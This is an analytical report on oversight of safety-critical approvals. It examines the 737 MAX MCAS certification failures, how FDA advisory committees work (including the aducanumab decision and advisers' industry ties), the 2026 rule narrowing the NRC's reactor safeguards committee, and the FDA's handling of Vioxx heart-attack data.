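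Another Boeing document, its analysis of single and multiple failures, might have exposed the problem. It considered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it saw no need to update the analysis when it added MCAS. This was a mistake, because MCAS had made a false reading from one sensor much more dangerous, which an analysis of only the worst combination could not show. A single false reading is also far more likely than two failures at once. Boeing kept the document internal, although European regulators had recommended including it in the certification submission.

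If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack after the pilots had used their trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and moved the stabilizer again. Boeing decided that several activations were no worse than one, reasoning that the crew would return the aircraft to trim each time.

The conclusion fails if the crew corrects only part of the movement. Suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot brings it back 1.5 degrees before releasing the switch, leaving it one degree out of position. After two such rounds it is two degrees out, and the third activation takes it to 4.5. According to AVweb's *MCAS Certification Flawed*, 2.5 degrees was about half the stabilizer's total travel, so 4.5 degrees would be close to the limit. A simulator session with an inattentive or overloaded pilot could have shown this, but Boeing's assumption excluded such a pilot.

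### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

During flight tests, Boeing found that the 737 MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to those conditions. The tail has less effect at low speed, so the software had to move it farther, and the limit for one activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. AVweb reported that in the same redesign Boeing reduced the system's main source of data to a single angle-of-attack sensor.

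The NTSB found that Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazard of the new version in a motion simulator, and that the hazard classification stayed at major. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no documented safety analysis of any MCAS software later than the high-speed version, which was two revisions older than the version the FAA certified. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, because a given movement of the tail has more effect at that speed, and concluded that it did not need to revise the written analysis.

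That reasoning overlooks that the stabilizer can move a long way at low speed and still be out of position when the aircraft accelerates. The manual trim wheel, which pilots must use after cutting off the electric motor, also becomes harder to turn as speed increases. The increase to 2.5 degrees should have prompted the FAA to ask whether the crew could still control the aircraft with the column after one full activation, and after two, but its engineers could have asked this only if they knew about the increase.

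The inspector general found that FAA staff involved in the flight tests knew about the change to MCAS, while certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not, Courthouse News reported. Boeing never submitted certification documents describing the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Its certification plans and preliminary safety assessment still described the earlier function. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the FAA had delegated its review of the MCAS safety documents to Boeing and did not do its own detailed analysis until January 2019, more than two months after the first crash, and several certification engineers got their first full picture of the system only then.

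Information was also missing inside Boeing. The company relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to judge how a change would affect the whole aircraft, but AVweb's *Even Boeing Test Pilots Lacked Details About MCAS* cites a Wall Street Journal report that test pilots did not know how strongly MCAS could act or that it depended on one sensor. Their approval was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared.

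The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA's review would probably have ended differently if its specialists had fully understood MCAS. The system used the stabilizer to change the feel of the control column, which the regulations had never anticipated. The reviewers believed that specialists who knew this would probably have required an issue paper, which formally records how the agency and the company will resolve an unusual question. Work on that paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

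### The separate decision on pilot training

A different group at the FAA, the Flight Standardization Board, decided how much training pilots needed to move from the previous 737 to the 737 MAX. Boeing wanted "Level B" training, which pilots can complete without a simulator. The FAA asked whether the many small differences between the aircraft might together require more training. Boeing replied that it had no precedent for counting the differences together and that FAA guidance did not require it to. The FAA accepted this on 26 January 2016, about two months before Boeing decided to strengthen MCAS.

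In early 2016, Boeing's draft operating manual for pilots still described MCAS. Boeing then removed the description, and no formal process ensured that safety, training and human factors specialists all agreed to the removal. The training board did not fully understand MCAS, so it could not properly judge what pilots needed to know about it.

The severity classification and the decision about pilot training depended on each other. Boeing based its severity class on the assumption that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond correctly, so the engineers needed to know what pilots would be taught. The training decision relied on the view that MCAS worked in the background, which was reasonable only if its failures were easy to handle. One meeting between the people responsible for each decision could have revealed this circular reasoning. FAA procedures called for the agency's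 operations specialists to join certification early, but the two groups communicated poorly.

Boeing had also assumed that 737 MAX pilots would have experience flying the previous model. But Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight had started flying the MAX as a new pilot.

### The two accidents

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, so it read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and it did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each activation but did not fully correct the last few. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

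A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, the captain cut off the stabilizer motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew landed safely. The flight shows that pilots could survive the failure, but that a competent crew needed several activations to identify it.

On 10 March 2019, one angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the other. The FAA had already told crews how to respond to a false MCAS activation. The pilots appear to have cut off the trim motor after the second activation, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, someone apparently switched the motor back on. MCAS then activated again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

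None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. They faced a combination of alarms that the simulator tests had left out, and repeated activations, which Boeing had considered no worse than a single activation.

### What the investigations blamed

The four main investigations all found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots did not hold and that the certification process had failed to test them. They gave different weight to the rules, to missing information and to the FAA's lack of staff. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* summarises the Department of Transportation inspector general's second report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021).

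| Investigation | The process | Information from Boeing | FAA staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Boeing and the FAA followed the rule for changed aircraft, but it dealt poorly with interactions between systems | Too fragmented for FAA specialists to understand MCAS | Shortages may have left too few specialists involved |
| Department of Transportation OIG | Both followed established procedures, but FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs | Boeing did not submit documents on the stronger MCAS | Engineers had trouble balancing certification and oversight |
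| NTSB | FAA guidance allowed untested assumptions about pilots | No finding | No finding |
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure | An aircraft could comply with the rules and still be unsafe | Boeing's management lacked transparency | The FAA was too close to Boeing and its oversight was grossly insufficient |

Two senior Republicans on the House committee said in response to the inspector general's first report that the FAA had followed its process and that some assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-examined (AJOT, *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*).

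The assumption about pilots best explains why Boeing originally classified the hazard as major. The assumption came from FAA guidance, and a well-informed reviewer who followed that guidance might have accepted it. Missing information better explains why the classification stayed the same after Boeing made MCAS stronger in 2016, which gave the FAA good reason to reconsider it. Staffing alone seems less important. More engineers could have asked more questions, but the FAA already employed people who knew about the change, and the information did not reach the colleagues who needed it.

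Boeing responded to the inspector general's first report by saying it was committed to transparency with the FAA and had made "robust improvements" to the system, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). The second report made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with them and set dates for acting on them, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness* (2021).

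### The criminal case

The criminal case against Boeing was about the training decision. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements about the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. Boeing admitted the facts, and the department agreed to defer prosecution in return for just over $2.5 billion, most of which went to airlines as compensation. The department judged senior managers less harshly than the House committee had, saying that the misconduct was not pervasive and that they had not facilitated it.

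Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, formerly the 737's chief technical pilot, with fraud. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. In 2024 the department decided Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In 2025 Boeing and the department agreed that the company would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest.

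Boeing's admission is good evidence that the training group received false information, but it does not show that anyone deliberately hid the stronger MCAS from the engineers who reviewed its safety, since some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it.

### The second review

When Boeing proposed a redesign, the FAA delegated none of the approval decisions. More than 40 engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked full time on the review, and by the agency's count it took more than 60,000 hours. That is about a quarter of the time the NRC spent reviewing NuScale's entire reactor design, though the FAA was reviewing only changes to one aircraft's flight control and display software and the related procedures and training.

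| Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|
| Acted on one angle-of-attack sensor | Compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Could act again each time the pilots used the trim switches | Acts once, and cannot act again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
| Moved the stabilizer by a set amount, whatever its position | Stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column |

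On both accident flights, the sensors differed by far more than 5.5 degrees, so the new software would not have acted. Boeing also fixed a warning that appears when the two sensors disagree. It had intended the warning for every 737 MAX, but the warning worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display.

This time Boeing prepared an integrated safety analysis that followed MCAS through the systems connected to it. The FAA's outside specialists had asked for a top-down check that Boeing had not missed dangerous combinations of failures, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Boeing and the FAA then found hazards that had played no part in the crashes. One was a very unlikely fault in the flight control computer that could have commanded the stabilizer to move and required a quick response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that detects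 and stops such commands. Boeing also found that some of the stabilizer's wiring broke the FAA's separation rules, and changed the wiring.

Boeing and the FAA tested the new design in an engineering simulator with Boeing's own pilots and airline crews of varying experience. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required every American airline pilot to complete special training before flying the aircraft. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. It did not replace the four-second assumption with a longer one.

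## What outside expert panels add: reactor safeguards and drug advisory committees

The FAA brought in specialists from outside the 737 MAX project only after two crashes. The FDA and the NRC have standing panels of outside experts, called advisory committees, that they can consult before making a decision. Members question the company and the agency's staff, mostly in public, and give advice that the agency is free to reject. The value of that advice depends heavily on who chooses the members, the questions and the cases the panel reviews.

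### A day in front of an FDA committee

The FDA has separate advisory committees for fields such as cancer, heart and kidney disease, and the nervous system. The agency decides whether to consult one about a drug, and it rarely does so for straightforward applications. If a drug has a new active ingredient, the law requires the FDA either to consult a committee before approving it or to explain why it did not.

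The FDA also picks the members, most of whom are academic doctors, scientists and statisticians. A consumer representative normally votes, while an industry representative takes part without voting. The agency can add temporary voting members for a particular meeting, such as a patient or a specialist in the disease.

The sponsor and the FDA's reviewers normally each write a briefing document, and the agency publishes both at least two days before the meeting. The FDA's document is often the first chance outsiders have to read its reviewers' doubts. The agency also writes the questions for the committee, and their wording can change how members vote. A member who thinks a drug is probably effective but unproven might vote yes if asked whether the benefits outweigh the risks and no if asked whether there is substantial evidence of effectiveness.

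At the meeting, the sponsor presents its case, the FDA's reviewers present theirs, and members question both. Patients, doctors and campaigners then speak in a public session. After a discussion, members vote simultaneously, so that nobody can be swayed by a colleague's vote, and each explains their vote. The explanations can be more useful than the count, because two members who vote no may want different things from the sponsor. The FDA makes its decision later, without the committee. A committee can also examine a drug already on sale, as one did with Vioxx in February 2001.

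### How often the FDA follows the vote

Zhang and colleagues examined 376 voting meetings held from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA's decision agreed with the committee's advice 78% of the time. A later study by Daval and colleagues covered 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021, and followed the FDA's actions until November 2022. According to Craven (2023), in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*, the agency followed 262 of 298 votes on approvals, withdrawals and safety actions, or 88%. The votes on approvals break down like this:

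| Committee's vote | Number of votes | FDA followed |
|---|---|---|
| For a first approval | 147 | 142 (97%) |
| Against a first approval | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| For a new use of an approved drug | 36 | 33 (92%) |
| Against a new use of an approved drug | 21 | 18 (86%) |

Among drugs seeking a first approval, the FDA turned down five that a committee had supported and approved 20 that a committee had opposed. Many of those 20 approvals came years after the vote, when the sponsor may have had new evidence, so not all of them were cases of the agency overruling its advisers. But the FDA rarely called the committee back to review any new evidence.

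In a commentary on the study, Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, wrote that the pattern suggested the FDA was really asking its advisers what stood in the way of approval. Kanter considered this leaning toward approval acceptable if it reflects what the public wants, but alarming if it reflects pressure from drug companies. Earlier research had found that the FDA followed positive and negative votes about equally often.

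None of these percentages measures how much influence the committees have. On first approvals, committees supported 71% of the drugs and the FDA approved 78%. If both had decided at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about 62% of the time (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22). They actually agreed 88% of the time, so their decisions are related, but most likely because both groups looked at the same trials. Both would support a drug with excellent results even if the FDA ignored the committee. Committee members also hear the FDA reviewers' opinion before they vote, so the FDA probably influences the committees too.

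To measure a committee's influence, a researcher would need to know what the FDA would have done without the meeting. Suppose FDA staff wrote down their intended decisions on 100 drugs beforehand, and the committee then agreed with them on 85. If the FDA ignored the committee, the two would still agree 85% of the time. If the committee changed the FDA's decision on five of the other 15, agreement would rise only to 90%. A researcher who only counts agreements can't distinguish this committee from one that changed no decisions but already agreed with the staff on 90 drugs.

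A committee can also have effects beyond its vote that neither study measures. A member's question may lead to a stronger label warning or another trial, and a sponsor that expects public questioning has a reason to prepare better answers.

The number of advisory committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Meetings with a vote on a first approval fell from 26 in 2012 to eight in 2021. This decline seems more important than the rate of agreement, because a committee cannot object to a drug that the FDA never brings to it.

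### Aducanumab

The best-known recent disagreement concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug developed by the American company Biogen. It is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, after an early analysis predicted that they would fail. Once the remaining data were included, patients on the high dose in one trial, EMERGE, had declined 22% more slowly than patients on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, ENGAGE, the high dose did not help.

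FDA staff also disagreed among themselves. The clinical team found EMERGE persuasive and looked for reasons why ENGAGE might have missed a real effect, such as differences in how much of the drug patients received. Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, thought the evidence as a whole did not show that aducanumab worked. When two trials test the same thing and produce opposite results, anyone who searches afterwards for flaws in the disappointing one will probably find some. A fair test would also look for flaws in the successful one, in the same way.

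The FDA and Biogen gave the committee a joint briefing document instead of the usual two separate ones. In it they mostly argued for the favourable interpretation, and they put Massie's review in an appendix. Members normally learn a lot by comparing the company's account with the agency's, and here they had to do that by comparing the main text with an appendix, though a joint document can save them from reading the same trial description twice. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely the FDA and Biogen had worked together.

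In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether EMERGE, considered without regard to the failed trial, ENGAGE, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The FDA then asked whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence of effectiveness. Nobody voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 by a different legal route, accelerated approval, which allows the agency to rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The FDA used the removal of amyloid as that measure. It had not asked the committee whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients, and an FDA official had told the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid as such a measure. The FDA did not call the committee back, and three committee members resigned.

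The FDA's decision can be defended on the grounds that patients had no drug that slowed the disease, and many were willing to accept an uncertain benefit. Two later antibodies that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, slowed decline modestly in large trials, so the argument that clearing amyloid helps patients looks stronger now than it did in 2020. But those results do not show that aducanumab works, and about a third of patients on its high dose had brain swelling, usually without symptoms. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 without finishing the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

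The committee clearly answered the question it was asked, but the FDA then based its approval on a question about amyloid that it had not put to the committee. The meeting still mattered because it gave doctors and insurers a detailed public account of the evidence's weaknesses, and some large hospitals declined to offer the drug. If the FDA had reconvened the committee in spring 2021 to ask about amyloid, it might have heard useful arguments on both sides before approving the drug rather than afterward.

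### Who has ties to the industry

People who know a disease well have often worked with the companies that develop treatments for it. The FDA checks the finances of its scientific advisers, excludes some from particular meetings, and can grant a waiver when it needs someone's expertise. David Knopman, a neurologist on the committee that considered aducanumab, had worked on one of the trials and did not take part in the meeting. If the FDA excludes advisers strictly, it may have to replace the person who best understands a trial with someone who knows the field less well.

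The agency has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives. Kanter and Toni Mankowitz studied nearly 240 voting meetings of 12 committees between 2013 and 2022. Millman (2026) reports in *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* that nearly 40% of the meetings included at least one representative with active ties to an advocacy group that drug companies fund. In 11% of the meetings, or roughly 26, a representative's group had received money from the company whose product was under review.

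The ties were most common on the nervous system committee, where 89% of meetings had a consumer representative from a group with drug company funding. Many of the ties were undisclosed, partly because the FDA's forms do not emphasise them. Even when a representative reports one to the FDA, the agency has no mechanism for telling the public.

These figures do not show that anybody voted differently because of the money. A group may take a company's grant and still criticise its drug. An average meeting had only one patient and one consumer representative, so their votes would rarely decide the outcome, but their personal testimony may carry more weight. The FDA could deal with much of the problem cheaply and without excluding anyone by asking every representative to name their organisation's funders and publishing the answers.

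### The FDA's use of panels since 2025

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to move away from panels that vote on individual drugs, partly because of the work they create for companies and staff. Sponsors rehearse for months, and FDA reviewers have to prepare documents and slides while their deadline for a decision approaches. A yes-or-no vote can also hide the conditions that members attach to it.

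The same year, the FDA held several discussions outside the formal committee system with experts it had selected, on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy. Such panels are quicker to arrange, but the agency does not have to follow the rules on public notice and balanced membership that apply to an advisory committee. An official who wants support for a decision could invite people who already agree with it.

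The FDA still uses formal committees. It held a contentious panel on peptides in July 2026 and ran a recruitment drive for members in September. General discussions of a class of drugs are useful, but they cannot replace a meeting on one application, where outsiders can ask why a sponsor left certain patients out of its analysis. In the aducanumab case, a general meeting on amyloid would have helped with the question the FDA failed to ask, but it probably would not have exposed the conflict between the two trials.

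### How the reactor safeguards committee works

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has a firmer legal position than any FDA panel. Congress wrote it into the Atomic Energy Act in 1957, and the law requires it to review applications to build and operate power reactors. The commissioners who head the NRC appoint up to 15 members for four-year terms. The committee reports to the commissioners, not to the staff whose work it examines. Members are part-time, and most have had careers in nuclear engineering or research.

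The committee's members draft a letter together, arguing over the wording until they reach a consensus, rather than voting on a list of questions from the agency. The NRC publishes the letter, and individual members can add their own comments. This takes longer than a vote, but it gives the commissioners the reasoning as well as the conclusion and lets the committee choose what to emphasize. On NuScale's boron problem, for example, the committee recommended approval but disagreed with the staff about what still needed work.

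The NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026) is the transcript of a June meeting at which the committee's leaders explained their current methods to the commissioners. The committee used to review an application chapter by chapter, once the staff had nearly finished. It now starts when the NRC accepts the application. Members ask how the plant controls the heat it generates, removes that heat and contains radioactive material. They also look for new fuels, coolants, materials and valves, and compare their list with the staff's in a short private meeting.

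Members then examine the unfamiliar features closely. For familiar ones, they check what part each plays in keeping the plant safe but usually do not challenge the technical details. After a series of meetings with the applicant, the committee hears the staff's conclusions and writes its letter. A design that uses well-understood technology, such as the small boiling water reactor planned for Clinch River in Tennessee, may need only one or two meetings.

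This gives the commissioners a different kind of check from the staff's review, which goes chapter by chapter and tests compliance with each requirement. Dave Petti, the committee's vice chair, illustrated the difference with two companies. An established vendor had compared its physics software with 100 or 200 experiments and come within 2% every time, while a company with an advanced reactor had about three and a half suitable experiments. Petti did not think the shortage should automatically stop the second company. He wanted the staff to ask how wrong the software could be and how much the error would affect the safety of the whole plant.

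Another company had measurements from four or five reactors that had operated, but their scale did not match that of its design. Following NRC guidance strictly would have meant building an expensive test facility. Petti preferred to test the company's software against the existing measurements. The guidance was based on water-cooled reactors operating close to their thermal limits, and the new designs may have much larger margins. An outside panel can therefore tell an agency that one of its criteria requires unnecessary work, which a reviewer working from a manual is less free to do.

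The committee was stricter on other points. It had seen a few applicants weaken or delete basic design criteria without an adequate reason, and it said computer models were not enough without experiments. Some applications met the limits on accident frequency and dose, but members had to search supporting files to find how close the fuel came to its temperature limit. One applicant marked so much material as proprietary that members had to read it on a screen and could not discuss it in the open meeting or describe the safety argument in the public letter they had to write.

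### The November 2026 rule

Executive Order 14300, which also set the NRC's new deadlines, directed the agency to reduce the committee's functions to the legal minimum and focus its reviews on "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues. The committee began applying this in June 2025. Its July 2026 letter on the NRC's proposed licensing overhaul concentrated on the novel aspects of five topics.

On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule to make the change permanent. The agency's announcement, which Newsroom America carried, describes the aim as focusing the committee on first-of-a-kind designs, emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise is most valuable. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investment newsletter that favours the rule, sets out the main provisions:

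- The NRC would no longer have to send the committee applications to renew a reactor's licence, of which it expects 85. The commissioners could still ask for advice on an unusual one.
- The committee would need the commissioners' approval to begin a general safety review of its own.
- Its reports would cover safety-significant parts of the reactor, and leave out subjects such as physical security and emergency planning beyond the site.
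- For factory-built reactors, questions settled when the NRC licensed the manufacturer would stay settled when a customer applied to install one.

The rule would also end the committee's reviews of the NRC's safety research, which take place every three years and account for most of the hours saved. Gayed reports an NRC estimate that dropping these reviews would save 73,100 hours, worth $16.1 million. Exempting a licence renewal saves 87.5 hours, about two weeks' work for one person, and $23,000 in travel. For all 85 renewals, the total is roughly 7,400 hours and $2 million. This is a small sum for the owners of 85 reactors, so the case for exempting renewals has to depend on avoiding delay and freeing members for harder work.

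That case is fairly good, because the plants have run for decades and NRC staff have already reviewed the application. Committee members work part-time, so a day spent on a routine renewal leaves less time for a sodium-cooled reactor. Well before the executive order, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) urged the commissioners to focus the committee on novel, safety-significant issues. It also wanted the committee to merge duplicate meetings. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, supports the rule. His support is some evidence in its favor because the committee had already started to streamline its work, although he also told the commissioners that their expectations and the executive order constrain the committee.

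Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) was more wary and asked what review capacity the change would remove. It also objected to the procedure. The NRC issued a direct final rule, which takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. If it receives such comments, it can fall back on an identical proposed rule it published the same day. This shortcut is reasonable for an uncontroversial correction, but a change to the independent check on the agency's own staff deserves a fuller public argument.

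Limiting the committee to novel issues also depends on someone recognising them. Boeing did not consider MCAS novel, partly because a tanker aircraft had a system with the same name. The committee is better placed than an applicant to judge what is novel, because it has no product to sell. But while every member used to read a document first, the committee now asks one member with the right expertise to recommend whether to review it. Halnon said this lets the committee deal with five or six documents at a meeting. It also makes the committee less likely to catch something that member misses.

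Limiting the reviews that the committee starts itself may matter more than ending routine renewal reviews. Under the regulations in force before the change, reproduced in FindLaw's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee could examine a general safety matter on its own initiative. When the committee recommends a new regulation, the NRC's *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* gives the commissioners 90 days to answer in writing, with reasons if they reject or postpone it, and requires the agency to publish both the recommendation and the answer.

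Those powers are useful when the agency does not think it has a problem. The commissioners can still refer a known concern to the committee, as they did with concrete cracking caused by a chemical reaction at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Members visited the site, held a public meeting and concluded that the owner and the NRC's staff had the problem under control. But without those powers, the committee would need the commissioners' permission to examine a hazard they had not noticed or would prefer not to reopen. The FDA's committees already work largely by invitation, and the FDA has been inviting them less often.

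## Vioxx: how the FDA handled a sponsor's heart attack data

Merck sold the arthritis painkiller Vioxx, its brand of rofecoxib, in the United States from May 1999 to September 2004. For the last four of those years, the FDA had the results of a large trial in which patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller. The label did not mention the finding until April 2002, and Merck, not the FDA, eventually took the drug off the market.

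### What the first trials could show

Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps maintain the stomach lining, so long-term users can develop bleeding ulcers. Vioxx blocked only COX-2, which Merck hoped would spare the stomach. But COX-1 also helps blood platelets clump, and COX-2 helps produce prostacyclin, which prevents clumping, so a drug that blocked only COX-2 might make clots more likely. In its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), a briefing for outside experts, Merck acknowledged this theoretical risk and said it had taken steps to study it before its largest trial.

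Merck applied for approval of Vioxx in November 1998, with safety data mainly from about 3,600 osteoarthritis patients who had taken the drug. FDA reviewers wanted more studies of its effect on the heart. According to The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*, they found it hard to draw conclusions from so few events, at different doses and over different periods. If one such patient in 200 normally has a heart attack each year, 3,600 people treated for six months would have about nine heart attacks. A drug that raised the risk by half would add four or five, too few to distinguish reliably from chance.

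The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, short-term pain and menstrual pain. The label did not mention heart attacks. At that point, Merck and the FDA both knew of a theory that the drug could raise heart attack risk and had some inconclusive data on it.

### The VIGOR trial

Vioxx still carried the stomach warning that other painkillers of its type had. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later told PBS that the agency required a longer trial that counted serious stomach complications. Merck ran that trial, called VIGOR, from January 1999 to March 2000. It randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The Vioxx dose was 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Patients took part for a median of nine months and were not allowed aspirin.

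Merck announced the trial's preliminary results in March 2000 and submitted the trial to the FDA on 29 June, asking it to remove the stomach warning. Most of the figures below come from *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee* by Li, the FDA statistician who reviewed the trial.

| Patients with the event | Vioxx (4,047) | Naproxen (4,029) | Risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen |
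|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ulcers, bleeds and perforations | 56 | 121 | 0.46 |
| The more dangerous of these | 16 | 37 | 0.43 |
| Confirmed serious clotting events, including heart attacks | 45 | 19 | 2.37 |
| Heart attacks alone | 20 | 4 | About 5 |
| All serious cardiovascular events reported by trial doctors | 111 | 50 | 2.22 |
| Deaths from any cause | 22 | 15 | About 1.5 |

Merck based its main heart analysis on events that an independent committee had confirmed as clots. Li also counted every cardiovascular event in the trial's records that a trial doctor had considered serious. This more than doubled the number of cases and gave almost the same ratio. Li concluded that there was "clear evidence" of increased risk compared with naproxen.

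Patients taking Vioxx had 21 fewer cases of dangerous stomach trouble than those taking naproxen, but 26 more confirmed clotting events. For a patient choosing between the two drugs, this comparison holds whether Vioxx harmed the heart or naproxen protected it. Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the FDA, likewise wrote that naproxen "would be the preferred drug" on cardiovascular safety.

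Doctors got a less complete account in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November. Berman points out in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the article gave the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen but reversed the comparison for heart attacks. Readers saw a relative risk of 0.2, which looks favorable, instead of a fivefold increase on Vioxx.

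The article also left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx, so it reported 17 against 4. Its authors later explained that these happened after the trial's cut-off date for heart events, which was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach events. Stopping the heart count early makes little sense in a trial where both outcomes matter. The omission also affected the article's conclusion that heart attacks were significantly more common only among the few patients who should have been taking aspirin because of existing heart disease. The journal's editors published an expression of concern in December 2005. The FDA, however, had data on all 20 heart attacks on Vioxx before its advisory committee met in February 2001, and Li's review showed that serious clotting events were 1.89 times as common on Vioxx even among patients with no medical need for aspirin.

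### How protective naproxen would have had to be

Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, as aspirin does. In the trial, clotting events occurred at a rate of 1.67 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.70 on naproxen. There were 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. If Vioxx had no effect of its own, naproxen would have had to prevent 58% of clotting events (1 − 0.70/1.67) and about 80% of heart attacks.

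Aspirin prevents a much smaller share of heart attacks. The Antithrombotic Trialists' Collaboration pooled trials in high-risk patients in 2002 and found that aspirin and similar drugs prevented about a quarter of serious vascular events and a third of non-fatal heart attacks. Aspirin prevented 44% of heart attacks in the Physicians' Health Study, a 1989 trial of healthy American doctors that produced one of the most favourable results. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, said in 2005 that naproxen "would have to be far better than aspirin", as quoted in California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Meetings on Safety of COX-2 Inhibitors Begin*.

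If naproxen prevented a quarter of clotting events, as aspirin does, the ratio of 2.37 would imply that Vioxx made those events about 1.8 times as common as on no drug (2.37 × 0.75). Even if naproxen cut heart attacks by the 44% seen in the doctors' trial, Vioxx would have made them 2.8 times as common (5 × 0.56). Merck's explanation could therefore be partly right and Vioxx still be dangerous.

VIGOR alone did not rule out the possibility that naproxen's protection explained the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of clotting events ran from 1.39 to 4.06, and at the lower end naproxen would have needed to prevent only 28% of those events. Some protection was plausible, because Merck had laboratory evidence that naproxen acted on platelets throughout the day, and naproxen patients in VIGOR had more bruises and nosebleeds. But as Targum noted, no placebo-controlled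 trial had tested whether naproxen prevented heart attacks. Eleven later observational studies, taken together, suggested that it reduced them by about 14%, and the studies Merck had funded found larger effects than the others. A reviewer in 2001 had good reason to treat harm from Vioxx as the more likely explanation for much of the difference, and to tell doctors so while that explanation was tested.

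### From the advisory meeting to the label

The FDA took the VIGOR trial to its arthritis advisory committee on 8 February 2001. In its briefing, Merck described the result as a 58% lower risk on naproxen, which is equivalent to a 137% higher risk on Vioxx. Merck argued that pooled data from its other trials showed no significant difference between Vioxx and either placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. It also cited two continuing trials in about 2,000 people with early Alzheimer's disease or memory problems, half of them on placebo. The committee, which also had the FDA reviewers' objections, advised the agency that doctors should know about the heart findings.

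After the meeting, Merck sent its sales representatives a bulletin telling them not to bring up VIGOR, according to *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memo by a Democratic congressman based on more than 20,000 pages of company documents. If a doctor asked about the study, they were to reply, "I cannot discuss the study with you." They also carried a "Cardiovascular Card", which suggested that patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs were eight times as likely to die of cardiovascular causes as patients on Vioxx. The card left out VIGOR and used data that the FDA considered unsuitable for comparing safety.

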